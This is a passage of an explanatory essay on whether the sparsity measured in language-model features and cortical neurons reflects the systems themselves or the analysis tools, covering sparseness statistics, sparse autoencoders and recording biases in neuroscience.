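# Is sparsity a property of neural network representations or a product of the analysis tool?

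## What does it mean to call a representation sparse?

A representation is sparse when only a few of its parts are active at once. Neuroscientists have applied the word to the brain for decades, mostly to the visual cortex, where they ask how many nerve cells respond to a given picture. AI researchers now apply it to language models. They break a model's internal state into many features, which are properties of the text such as "is written in French", and usually find that any one passage involves only a few of them. Researchers in both fields worry about such findings because the result depends on the instrument and the choice of statistic. The AI tools are also designed to favor sparse answers. Whether the sparsity belongs to the network or to the analysis is hard to settle without first saying what is supposed to be sparse, and there are at least four candidates.

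### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation, though people also use that word for a single number in the list. Each position in the list is a neuron. Small language models have several hundred neurons per layer, and large ones have many thousands.

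An activation with two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, with one neuron's value on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. An activation with thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the same geometry applies. A direction is an arrow from the origin, and we can measure how far an activation extends along any direction, even one that doesn't line up with an axis. A basis is a set of directions, as many as there are dimensions, such that every point can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The neuron axes form one basis. Rotating the axes together about the origin gives another, and there are infinitely many such rotations.

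All this would matter little if each neuron responded to one thing that people can name. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for left-facing curves. But neurons in real networks often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features along other directions.

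### Three measures

Population sparseness describes how few units (nerve cells, network neurons, or anything else that can be active) respond to a given input, while lifetime sparseness describes how few inputs a given unit responds to. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) remarked that earlier experimenters and modellers seemed to treat the two as interchangeable.

If units are either on or off, the averages agree, because both count the same filled entries in the table. The distributions behind the averages can still differ completely. Suppose that, of a hundred nerve cells, the same five respond to every picture and the rest never respond. Only 5% of each row is filled, which looks sparse, but the five active cells don't distinguish one picture from another. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021) call such correlated responses pseudosparseness in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system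 of primates*.

The simplest measure of sparsity is L0, the number of units with a non-zero value, usually averaged over inputs. It suits a tool that sets most of its outputs to exactly zero. But nerve cells fire stray spikes, and many network layers produce small values that are rarely exactly zero, so in these cases the researcher has to pick a threshold. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, set the threshold at four spikes for small groups of simulated cells and noted that a higher threshold gives higher sparseness.

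Reduced kurtosis avoids the threshold by looking at the shape of the whole distribution. For N cells responding to one stimulus, Lehky and colleagues compute

K = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)⁴ / ((N − 1)s⁴) − 3

where rᵢ is the response of cell i, r̄ is the mean response and s the standard deviation. The fourth power lets a few extreme values count for a great deal. Subtracting 3 puts the Gaussian distribution, the ordinary bell curve, at zero, and a positive score means heavier tails than a bell curve has.

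The third measure, the Treves–Rolls ratio, came out of theoretical work on the capacity of neural networks:

a = (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)

If all n responses are equal, a is 1. If only one is non-zero, a is 1/n. As *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* points out, the ratio works for graded as well as on–off responses and assumes nothing about the form of their distribution. Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, turned it round and rescaled it:

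S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

S runs from 0, when all responses are equal, to 1, when only one is non-zero. The formula measures lifetime sparseness when the rᵢ are one cell's responses to n stimuli, and population sparseness when they are n cells' responses to one stimulus. Vinje and Gallant recorded a cell in a macaque's primary visual cortex (V1) that scored 0.16 when a film covered only the patch of the visual field that drives the cell directly, and 0.53 when the film was four times as wide.

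Many other measures exist. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) checked the common ones against six properties that a sparsity measure should have, and only the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality, had all six. None of these measures sets a threshold above which a code counts as sparse. Zylberberg and DeWeese consider this a major source of confusion, because people use "sparse" both to compare two networks and to describe a single one.

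### What a rotation does to the score

Take four units and four inputs, and let each input activate exactly one unit at strength 1. The patterns are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. Now rotate the space so that they become

(½, −½, ½, ½), (−½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, ½) and (½, ½, ½, −½).

The four arrows still have length 1 and are still perpendicular to one another, and rotating back recovers the originals exactly. The next layer of a network could undo the rotation when it multiplies its input by its weights. The scores for each pattern are as follows, with S computed on magnitudes because it was designed for firing rates, which cannot be negative.

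| | L0 | S | Reduced kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit active | 1 | 1 | −1.25 |
| After the rotation | 4 | 0 | −1.25 |

L0 and S each go from one end of their range to the other. The same happens down the columns of the response table, where each unit used to respond to one input in four and now responds equally strongly to all of them.

This particular rotation happens to leave the kurtosis unchanged. Three values of 1/2 and one of −1/2 have the same deviations from their mean as three zeros and a one, but with opposite signs, which the fourth power removes. The original pattern is as sparse as possible, yet it scores below a bell curve because it has only four units. One active unit among a hundred would score about 94. Lehky and colleagues found the same effect of population size in real recordings. Responses of V1 cells to striped patterns had a median reduced kurtosis of 2.24 in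 a population of 66 cells and −0.72 in populations of ten drawn from the same data set.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a two-dimensional version of the rotation. Two features initially lie along the two neuron axes. After both are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, although the feature directions are still perpendicular. Such mixed responses depend on the choice of coordinate system, so a low sparseness score for the neurons does not rule out a high score in another basis.

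Some data is not sparse in any basis. In an isotropic Gaussian cloud, every coordinate independently follows the same bell curve, and the density at a point depends only on its distance from the origin, so the cloud looks the same after any rotation. Non-orthogonal axes do not help either, because a weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian and has a reduced kurtosis of zero. Whether a sparse basis exists therefore depends on the data, even though the score for any one basis can be misleading.

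### Principal components and dictionaries

The standard way to choose a basis from data is principal component analysis (PCA). It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. PCA makes the coefficients uncorrelated, but it does not favour sparse ones. The first few coefficients often have high explained variance, meaning that they reproduce most of the variation in the data.

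In *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning*, Graham uses a drawing that the vision scientist David Field published in 1994 to show why PCA can miss a sparse description. The data points lie along two lines that cross at a slant. PCA's axes run along neither line, so describing a typical point takes a moderate amount of both. Axes along the lines would describe each point with one large number and one near zero. PCA cannot find these axes because it uses only variances and correlations. It would choose the same axes for a featureless Gaussian cloud with matching variances and correlations as it does for this data.

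A sparse dictionary gives up two of PCA's restrictions. Its directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the space has dimensions:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x is the activation (or the image), the d's are the dictionary's directions, and the f's are weights, nearly all of them zero for any given x. Because the dictionary has more directions than x has dimensions, many different sets of weights give the same x, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them.

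*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) shows this with colours. Suppose three arrows in a plane, 120° apart, represent red, green and blue. Equal amounts of the three cancel out, so a dark red (red at one third, no green or blue) lands on the same point as a salmon pink (red at full strength, green and blue at two thirds). If at most two weights can be non-zero, each point corresponds to only one colour, but the plane can no longer represent salmon or white, which contain all three. The sparsity limit determines which colour is recovered from a point, and the result is correct only if the original colour was sparse, so salmon pink would be recovered as dark red.

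### From the visual cortex to language models

Graham traces the idea in neuroscience to Horace Barlow in 1972. Part of its appeal, as Olshausen explains in a tutorial, is that a sparse code balances how many things it can distinguish against how easy it is to read. With twenty on–off units, a code that uses one unit at a time is easy to read but can distinguish only 20 things. A code that uses every combination can distinguish about a million but is hard to read. A code that uses three units at a time can distinguish 1,140 and is still fairly easy to read.

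Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, connected the idea to the statistics of the visual world. He applied a range of filters to 55 photographs of natural scenes and found that the kurtosis of the outputs peaked when the filters' bandwidths matched those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex. The paper that made sparse coding a standard model followed two years later. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wrote small patches of natural images as weighted sums of dictionary directions and let a learning algorithm look for the dictionary that minimised

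(reconstruction error) + λ × (a charge for spreading activity over many weights).

The constant λ sets how much accuracy the algorithm will give up for sparseness. Starting from 192 random patterns, the algorithm learned small, oriented, edge-like patches, much like the stimuli that drive simple cells in V1. PCA on natural images does not produce such patches. A companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996), explains that this is because PCA learns only from correlations between pairs of pixels, and it takes at least three points to tell that something is a line.

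One of Olshausen and Field's controls helps separate the effect of the tool from that of the data. With the learned dictionary, the weights had a kurtosis of 20. With the random starting dictionary and the same λ, the kurtosis was 7.0, still well above that of a bell curve, which they attributed to "sparsification", the effect of the penalty itself. Both cases used natural images, which may also have contributed to the 7.0. Still, a dictionary that contained no information about images gave a sparse-looking output, so the two values must be compared to see how much learning added. The random dictionary is an early example of a null model, a case with the structure of interest removed to see what the method produces without it. Olshausen and Field also ran the opposite check, on artificial images they had composed from known sparse parts, and the algorithm recovered the parts.

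Interpretability researchers arrived at the same model by a different route. The superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues explored in small artificial networks, holds that a network can store more features than it has dimensions, as long as few of them are active at once. Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, two features in a single neuron. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. The first feature adds 1 to the neuron's value and the second subtracts 1. A decoder that interprets positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². This decoder recovers a share of each feature's variance equal to 1 − p/(1 − p). That share is 99% for features present 1% of the time, 57% for features present 30% of the time, and zero for features present half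 the time. A linear decoder recovers at most half of the variance, however rare the features are.

Sparsity is therefore a premise of the superposition hypothesis. The arithmetic gives a reason to expect sparse features in a network that packs in many more features than dimensions and reads them back reliably, but it is not evidence that a particular trained language model is such a network.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns the premise into a tool. It is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, write its basic form as

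f = σ(W_enc z + b_enc),  ẑ = W_dec f + b_dec

where z is the activation, ẑ the reconstruction, and σ a function that sets many values to zero, for instance all negative ones. Each entry of f is a latent. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, normally more numerous than the neurons in z. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty on f)

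sometimes with a further term that keeps latents from falling permanently silent. This is the 1996 objective again. The difference is in how the weights come about: Olshausen and Field's algorithm searched for the best weights afresh for every image, while an SAE computes them in one pass. Some newer designs drop the penalty and fix the number of active latents outright. Lee and colleagues complain that either way the field imposes sparsity "with little justification".

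*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the architecture behind today's language models, and extracted many latents that people could interpret. Others soon did the same for larger models such as GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2.

### Four claims in one word

Someone who says that a language model's representations are sparse may be claiming any of the following.

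1. The neurons are seldom active.
2. Some dictionary describes the activations sparsely.
3. That dictionary is unique, so that another sound analysis would find the same directions.
4. The network computes with those directions.

Sparsity in the sense of seldom-active neurons is the easiest to check, because the check needs only a measure, a choice of inputs and perhaps a threshold, with no dictionary. The choice of inputs matters. Graham stresses that a system is only ever sparse for some set of inputs, and a code that is sparse for photographs need not be sparse for random noise. If neurons are seldom active, their activity also has a sparse description, because the neurons themselves can serve as the dictionary. But a code can have a sparse description even when its neurons are often active. In the rotated four-unit code, all the units are active on every input, yet a dictionary of four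 directions describes their activity with one non-zero weight per input.

Saying that a representation has a sparse description means little without numbers. If the dictionary contains one direction for every activation in the data set, every activation has an L0 of 1 and no reconstruction error, even when the data are a Gaussian cloud. An informative claim has to give the dictionary size, the L0 and the error on fresh data, and it is much more informative if it also reports the results of the same procedure on a null model.

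Uniqueness is harder to establish than the colour example suggests. There, the three directions were known and only the weights were in doubt. In a trained language model, the directions are unknown too, so the analyst has to estimate both together. An analyst can read a feature's value off the activations without recovering the underlying directions (up to their order, sign and scale). Shi and colleagues, who grade evidence about features on a six-level scale, distinguish these two results.

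A sparse description can be accurate without describing a computation. Olshausen and Field's dictionary, for example, sparsely describes photographs, which do not compute anything. A sparse description of a network's activations could in principle also capture only statistical patterns that the activations inherit from the text, and not how the network gets from its input to its output. Evidence that it describes the computation has to come from interventions, in which researchers change the activation along one direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the direction's supposed role predicts. Replacing the whole activation with its sparse reconstruction is a weaker test, because, as Shi and colleagues warn, a substitute can leave the model's behaviour intact without reproducing the original computation.

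## How much of the sparseness measured in the cortex comes from the recording method?

Nerve cells signal by firing spikes, electrical pulses about a millisecond long. No instrument captures all the spikes of all the cells in even a small piece of cortex, whereas anyone with a copy of an artificial neural network can read the value of every neuron on every input. Neuroscientists therefore have to work with a sample of cells, and often with an indirect trace of their spikes. Electrodes placed between cells tend to make the cortex look less sparse than it is. Calcium imaging, which films cells as they light up, tends to make the cells look more selective than their spikes are.

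### Cells that electrodes miss

An extracellular electrode picks up the voltage of every spike fired nearby. To separate the cells, researchers use spike sorting, in which software groups spikes by size and shape and assigns each group to a supposed cell, or unit. A single electrode can in principle distinguish cells up to about 50 micrometres away. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (2015) estimates that about a hundred cells lie within that distance, but researchers generally report fewer than ten.

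Some cells may go undetected because they don't fire during the session. Spike sorting may also fail to separate cells that do fire. Pedreira, Martinez and colleagues (2012) point out in *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?* that the size of a spike falls with roughly the square of the cell's distance from the electrode. In tissue as dense as the rat hippocampus, more than 30 cells around one electrode should produce spikes of 60 to 70 microvolts, which are very hard to tell apart by size.

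In a test of spike sorting, three experts sorted 95 simulated ten-minute recordings, each containing between 2 and 20 cells, without knowing the right answers. The number of correctly identified cells levelled off at 8 to 10, even when the recording contained more. In the crowded recordings, the experts missed about 80% of the cells that fired less than once every two seconds and about 50% of the others. Most of the errors came from merging two or more cells into one unit.

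Suppose that 10 cells in a hundred are busy and 90 are quiet. An expert with those miss rates, 50% for busy cells and 80% for quiet ones, would find 5 busy cells and 18 quiet ones, and would conclude that 22% of cells are busy. Merging two selective cells into one unit adds to the error, because the unit responds to everything that either cell responds to, so its measured lifetime sparseness is too low. Selection also used to start before any sorting. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, a 2022 review, describes how experimenters would advance a single electrode slowly through the cortex until they found a cell that fired vigorously.

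Electrodes that detect cells only by their spikes could miss a large population of cells that almost never fire. Shoham, O'Connor and Segev made this argument in 2006 and compared such cells to dark matter, which astronomers cannot observe directly. According to the review, they suggested that over 90% of cortical neurons are silent.

Some evidence for nearly silent cells comes from statistics. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, reanalysed recordings from the medial temporal lobe of epilepsy patients, a region that includes the hippocampus and where some cells respond to pictures of one particular person. The patients had seen about 100 different pictures. The published data gave the number of units that responded to none of the pictures, to one, to two and so on. If every cell responded to the same share α of pictures, the probability that a cell responds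 to k out of S pictures would be

P(k) = [S! / (k!(S − k)!)] × αᵏ(1 − α)ˢ⁻ᵏ

No single value of α, the fraction of pictures a cell responds to, came close to fitting the hippocampal data. A model with two populations fitted well, with 7% of cells responding to 2.6% of pictures and the other 93% to only 0.1%.

With these values, about 15 of every 100 cells would respond to at least one of 100 pictures. Those 15 would respond to 1.8 pictures each on average, while the average over all 100 cells is below 0.3, so a researcher who describes only the responsive cells would overstate the average number of pictures per cell more than sixfold. The fit was poorer in the other areas, and Magyar and Collins offer the two populations as an approximation, because such data cannot separate groups of cells with similar values of α. The estimate also covers only cells that the electrodes detected.

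### Finding cells by touch

Cell-attached recording avoids much of this bias because a cell doesn't have to fire to be found. The researcher lowers a glass pipette until its tip touches a cell, and recognises the contact by a change in the pipette's electrical resistance. Because the pipette is attached to the cell, there is little doubt about which cell produced the recorded spikes.

In *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008) used this method on 145 cells in awake rats. They played a preselected set of tones, frequency sweeps, noise bursts and natural sounds instead of searching for the sound that drives each cell best. Such searches are common in single-cell studies but reveal little about how many cells respond to a given sound. They called a response "well-driven" if the cell's firing rate rose by more than 20 spikes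 per second, equivalent to one extra spike in a 50-millisecond window. Fewer than 5% of cells met this standard in any given window, whatever the type of sound.

The 20-spike threshold is arbitrary, as the paper says, but a looser criterion also gave a low figure. Only about 10% of cells showed any statistically detectable increase in firing in a given window, and half showed no detectable change in any window. The figure was low because many cells didn't respond at all, and the responses of the others were often brief and usually small. Narrow tuning was not the reason, since the cells that responded often did so to a wide range of tones. The most active cells had narrow spikes, which suggests that many of them were inhibitory cells, which suppress the activity of other cells.

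Before the sounds began, 16% of the cells produced half of all the spikes. The median cell fired 2.8 spikes per second, and the mean was 4.9. The distribution of firing rates was close to lognormal (the logarithms of the rates followed a bell curve). Earlier researchers had usually reported an exponential distribution, which contains more cells that fire less than once in ten seconds. Hromádka and colleagues thus found fewer nearly silent cells than the standard description implied, even though their method was well suited to finding them. They could still have missed cells that never fire, because they included a cell only if it produced at least one spike, to be sure it was a nerve cell and not a glial (supporting) cell.

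Barth and Poulet, in *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex* (2012), reviewed such work across the primary sensory areas and reached a similar conclusion, that a minority of cells fires most of the spikes. They also found that firing is highest in the middle and deep layers of the cortex and much rarer in the upper layers, where some cells are silent. Yet the upper cells receive plenty of input. Their internal voltage fluctuates in a way that Barth and Poulet call "decidedly non-sparse", but it seldom reaches the level that triggers a spike. Whether these cells appear sparse therefore depends on whether an instrument records their spikes or their internal voltage.

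### Filming cells instead

In calcium imaging, cells carry a protein that glows more brightly when calcium binds to it. Calcium flows into a cell when the cell fires, so a microscope can film the activity of hundreds or thousands of cells at once. A cell that contains the protein is in principle visible even if it is silent, which removes the main bias of electrodes.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) filmed 1,225 cells in one awake macaque and 982 in another while the monkeys looked at 2,250 natural images (*Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*). They counted a response as strong if it exceeded half of that cell's maximum. The average image strongly activated 0.49% of the cells in the first monkey (about six cells) and 0.42% in the second (about four). The average cell responded strongly to 0.49% of the images in the first monkey and 0.41% in the second.

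Average population sparseness and average lifetime sparseness have to agree whenever responses count only as strong or not strong, but Tang and colleagues present the agreement as a finding.

Tang and colleagues' figure of about 0.5% is a tenth of the one from the rat auditory cortex, but the two are hard to compare because the species, the brain area and the definition of a strong response all differ. Tang and colleagues also looked only at an upper layer, where Barth and Poulet's work suggests there is less firing. The brightness of their indicator, GCaMP5, is proportional to the firing rate only between 10 and 150 spikes per second. *Ocular dominance-dependent binocular combination of monocular neuronal responses in macaque V1* (2024) notes that responses below this range may look weaker than they would with electrodes, and responses above it stronger. Tang and colleagues knew that they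 could miss weak responses, and they chose the half-maximum rule over the usual sparseness ratios partly because it depends less on those responses.

The rule leaves out many responses that carry information about the image. When Tang and colleagues trained a decoder to identify which of the 2,250 images a monkey had seen, it was right 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other, using all the responses. With only the strongest 0.5% of responses, accuracy was 28% and 21%, more than half of what it was with all the responses. But reaching 99% of full performance took the strongest 40% of responses in one monkey and 30% in the other. The 0.5% figure is therefore a fair estimate of how many cells are near their peak, but it underestimates how many help to represent the image. Another bias makes the responses look less sparse. Many cells were too dim at rest to see, so Tang and colleagues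 located cells by their responses, and their total left out any cell that no image activated.

### The same stimuli with both methods

Comparisons between laboratories can't isolate the effect of the instrument, because the animals, stimuli and analysis usually differ too. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021) compares two data sets from the Allen Institute that avoid most of these differences. One contained 41,578 imaged neurons from 170 mice, and the other contained 11,030 electrically recorded neurons from 52 mice. All the neurons came from the same five visual areas, and nearly all were probably excitatory. The mice saw the same moving and static gratings (striped patterns), photographs and film clips, in nearly identical apparatus.

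Electrodes and imaging gave similar results for what cells prefer, such as the direction or speed of a grating, but different results for how many cells respond and how selective they are. Siegle and colleagues called a cell responsive if it reacted significantly on at least a quarter of the presentations of its preferred stimulus. Imaging gave a smaller share of responsive cells and higher lifetime sparseness than electrodes did, for every type of stimulus and in every area.

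The two recording methods also gave different pictures of what the visual cortex does. Siegle and colleagues grouped cells by which of four types of stimulus they responded to reliably. In the imaging data, the largest group responded reliably to none of the four, and only about 10% of the cells responded reliably to all of them. In the electrode data, about 40% responded reliably to all four, and the group that responded to none was empty. Raising the threshold for a reliable response in the electrode data from 25% to 40% of presentations made the two sets of groups look much alike.

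Matching the samples by cortical layer, or by how much the mice ran, made little difference to the gap between imaging and electrode recordings. Siegle and colleagues also recorded with electrodes from mice that carried the calcium indicator, and found no change in the cells' responses that could explain the gap. The remaining possible explanations were the instruments and the processing of their signals. Imaging requires four steps to get from spikes to a selectivity score.

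1. Each spike lets some calcium into the cell, and the glow takes about a third of a second to fade. In a burst, the spikes follow one another faster than that, so their calcium adds up.
2. The indicator, here GCaMP6f, binds calcium cooperatively, so brightness grows faster than the calcium concentration. In the model that Siegle and colleagues fitted, binding at low concentrations rises with the power 2.42, and doubling the calcium increases it more than fivefold.
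3. Software converts the noisy brightness trace into a list of events, each with a time and a size. It looks for the list that minimises (misfit to the trace) + λ × (number of events). The second term is an ℓ0 penalty, much like the penalties in sparse autoencoders. Siegle and colleagues set λ separately for each cell so that the smallest event was at least twice the noise level.
4. The response to a stimulus is the total size of the events that occur while it is on the screen.

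Isolated spikes tend to disappear in the third step. In cells recorded with both methods at once, about 75% of the 100-millisecond windows that contained spikes showed no event. The third step preserves bursts, which the second step has already magnified.

Suppose that a cell fires a burst of four spikes to one grating and a single spike to each of three others. Its lifetime sparseness, S, which runs from 0 to 1, is 0.47. If the single spikes produce no events, only the burst is left and S rises to 1, even though the cell's firing hasn't changed.

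Siegle and colleagues tried three kinds of correction and measured the remaining gap with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

Changing the event detection had a very large effect. Extracting events from 3,095 imaged V1 neurons with another algorithm, which has no sparsity penalty, lowered the selectivity scores below those from electrodes, and most cells scored close to zero. One cell's orientation selectivity (on a similar scale from 0 to 1) was 0.91 with the penalty and 0.45 without it. Discarding events smaller than three to four times the noise level brought lifetime sparseness closest to the electrode values, and a threshold of four to five times the noise level reproduced the original, sparser result. The same imaging data can therefore give higher or lower selectivity than electrode recordings, depending on how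 the software detects events.

The algorithm without a penalty also distorts the results. In the recordings made with both methods at once, it produced false events in 21% of windows without a spike, compared with 8% for the algorithm with the penalty. False events are always positive, so they don't cancel out. They add a constant background to every response, which makes a cell look less selective than it is. No single threshold made the two methods agree on both selectivity and the share of responsive cells. Siegle and colleagues advise against tuning the threshold until the methods agree, since this assumes that the electrode data are correct.

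The second correction worked in the opposite direction, making the electrode data resemble imaging data. Siegle and colleagues fed the recorded spikes into a model of the calcium indicator, added realistic noise, and ran the same penalised event detection on the simulated traces. If imaging and electrodes differ only in how they register spikes, the result should look like the real imaging data. It mostly did for lifetime sparseness with moving gratings. Nearly every cell became more selective, and the average distance between the electrode and imaging distributions fell from 0.41 to 0.14. Random subsamples of the imaging data differed from each other by 0.064, so a real gap remained, and it was larger for static gratings, photographs and films. Another 1,000 combinations of model settings, tested on one recording session, did little better.

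The simulation by Siegle and colleagues includes both the indicator and the event detection, so it leaves open how much each contributes. It also did not close the gap in the share of responsive cells, because the roughly 8% of cells that switched between responsive and unresponsive did so in about equal numbers each way.

This suggested that the electrodes were sampling different cells from those imaged. Siegle and colleagues tested this by keeping only the most active imaged cells, which made the shares of responsive cells similar. But they had to discard between 61% and 93% of the imaged cells, depending on the area, and the remaining cells were even more selective than the full set, which widened the gap in selectivity between the two methods. Filtering the electrode data worked better. A nerve cell needs a short pause after each spike, so two spikes in very quick succession within one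 unit must come from different cells. Keeping only units without such spike pairs brought both measures closer to the imaging data.

Even then the imaged cells were more selective. Siegle and colleagues suggest that some units may still contain spikes from neighbouring cells, or that the sorting missed spikes at the ends of bursts. They also raise the possibility that a cell's calcium carries information about the stimulus that does not show up in its spikes. In that case the two methods would measure different things, and no correction should make them agree completely.

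### What survives the corrections

The unequal distribution of firing is the finding that depends least on the recording method, because it appears even with the methods least biased against quiet cells. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* compares cell-attached recordings from the touch area of the mouse cortex with recordings from the visual cortex made with Neuropixels, silicon probes with hundreds of active recording sites. The slower-firing half of the cells produced 4.1% of all spikes in the cell-attached data and 8.7% in the Neuropixels data. The comparison is rough because the brain areas and the animals' behaviour differed. Still, the gap between the two figures is in the direction expected if electrodes miss quiet cells, and it is small compared with the inequality that both methods found.

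In the cell-attached data, only 14 of 106 cells fired less than once in a hundred seconds, which contradicts the claim that over 90% of neurons are silent. The review estimates that in a column of mouse sensory cortex, about 15% of cells are silent by that standard, another 25% fire less than once a second, and about 25% fire more than ten times a second. It concludes that the dark matter problem is a "non-problem" because the missing cells are mostly slow rather than silent. *Stimulation-mediated reverse engineering of silent neural networks* (2023) still cites evidence that more than half of the brain's neurons are silent, but it includes cells that fire at very low rates. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how rarely a cell must fire to count as silent.

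Recordings from newer probes confirm that electrodes miss many cells, but they don't show that the missed cells are unusual. Ye, Shelton and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-high-density Neuropixels probes improve detection and identification in neuronal recordings*, built a probe with recording sites only 6 micrometres apart. They then resampled its recordings to simulate what an older probe would have picked up from the same spikes. They found more than twice as many visually responsive cells in the dense recordings as in the simulated ones, or 1.7 times as many under strict quality rules. With equal numbers of cells, the two sets of recordings were equally good for identifying the image on the screen. However, they counted only cells with reliable responses to images, so their result provides little evidence about cells that hardly respond to anything.

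The evidence for high selectivity in single cells is weaker. Siegle and colleagues reproduced much of the difference between imaging and electrode recordings by passing ordinary spike trains through a model of the indicator and the event detection. Spike recordings also show many cells that are not very selective. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) reports Neuropixels recordings from three visual areas of the mouse, where the researchers found cells with non-sparse responses to natural images, as they had in macaques. In its 2025 preprint, the lifetime sparseness of 999 mouse cells formed a continuum, with no separate sparse group. These were cells whose responses a model could predict well, so the share of non-sparse cells in the whole population may be different.

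The finding that few cells respond strongly at any one moment has better support. Hromádka and colleagues obtained their figure of under 5% without using a calcium indicator or sorting mixed spikes. Their method might have missed cells that never fire, but including those cells would only have lowered the figure. The exact percentage still depends on their threshold and on the 50-millisecond window. The 0.5% figure from monkey V1 is less certain because it depends on the half-maximum rule and on an indicator that may miss weak responses.

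Unequal firing on its own is weak evidence for a sparse code, because much of the inequality seems to come from lasting differences between cells. According to the 2022 review, cells that fire fast during sleep tend to fire fast in waking animals too, and a cell's average rate depends mostly on its resting rate, not on how often something excites it. The inequality may therefore be only pseudosparseness, in which the same few cells are active whatever the stimulus. Hromádka and colleagues' figure avoids this problem because they counted increases over each cell's baseline.

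## Can responses look sparse without a sparse code?

Even in a complete recording of every cell's spikes, responses can look sparse without a sparse code. In a sparse code, each stimulus should activate a few cells, and different stimuli should activate different ones. The usual statistics measure heavy tails or unequal values, which a population can have without this pattern. Contrast that varies from image to image is enough to produce heavy tails, and so is a nonlinear step that discards information. The values may be unequal because the same few cells fire whatever the animal sees. The tails may also be just as heavy along random directions as along those in a sparse dictionary.

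### Contrast that varies from patch to patch

The simplest model of a visual cell is a linear filter, which multiplies each pixel of an image patch by a weight and adds the results. If the weights sum to zero, a uniform patch gives an output of zero at any brightness, and doubling the contrast of a patch doubles the output.

Photographs contain large areas with little contrast, such as sky, and smaller areas with a lot, such as foliage. Suppose that nine patches in ten have low contrast, and that the filter's outputs on them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On the remaining patches, the outputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4. Neither curve has heavy tails. The average fourth power of a bell curve centred on zero is 3σ⁴, where σ is its standard deviation, so for the mixture

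variance = 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 4² = 2.5

average fourth power = 3 × (0.9 × 1⁴ + 0.1 × 4⁴) = 79.5

reduced kurtosis = 79.5 / 2.5² − 3 = 9.72

The 9.72 comes entirely from the mixing. For any mixture of centred bell curves, the reduced kurtosis is three times the variance of σ² divided by the square of the mean of σ², so it is positive whenever contrast varies. The calculation doesn't involve edges or other shapes in the image, or the shape of the filter. This may partly explain why Olshausen and Field's random dictionary already had a kurtosis of 7.0 on natural images. It also makes high kurtosis a poor guide to which filters a visual system should have. A filter that just subtracts one pixel from its neighbour can score higher than filters that resemble real cells.

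In this example, only lifetime sparseness is inflated, because a patch's contrast scales the outputs of all the filters together. If many such filters are applied to one patch, their outputs follow a single bell curve whose width depends on the contrast, and the reduced kurtosis across the population is close to zero.

The opposite happens when cells differ in how strongly they respond. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, showed monkeys 806 photographs of objects and recorded 674 cells in a region involved in object recognition. Population sparseness was higher than the selectivity of single cells, mainly because the population mixed cells with wide and narrow ranges of response. By the same arithmetic as before, if a tenth of the cells have a standard deviation of 4 and the rest have 1, the population's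 responses to each image will have a reduced kurtosis of about 9.72, even if each cell's responses follow a bell curve. Dividing each cell's responses by their standard deviation removes this effect.

Removing the effect of contrast takes more care. An image is a sum of waves, and researchers often make a control image by shifting each wave at random, which keeps the strength of every wave but destroys the shapes. *Sparsely distributed contours dominate extra-striate responses to complex scenes* (2008) shows that this also evens out local contrast. So if kurtosis falls on the scrambled images, the cause could be the loss of edges or the loss of contrast variation. A better control would keep the contrast variation and remove the edges, for instance by giving each patch of noise the contrast of a real patch. If real patches then produce higher kurtosis than the noise patches, the difference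 must come from something other than contrast.

### Steps that discard information

Cells cannot fire at negative rates, so models of them usually end with a nonlinear step, most commonly a threshold. Complex cells respond to a stripe of the right orientation anywhere in their patch of the visual field, so models of them need a different step. The standard model squares the outputs of two filters and adds the results, which discards the stripe's exact position.

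These steps raise sparseness scores even when the input has no structure. The table below shows their effect on Gaussian noise, which has no sparse description in any basis. S is the rescaled Treves–Rolls ratio, calculated for a very large number of responses.

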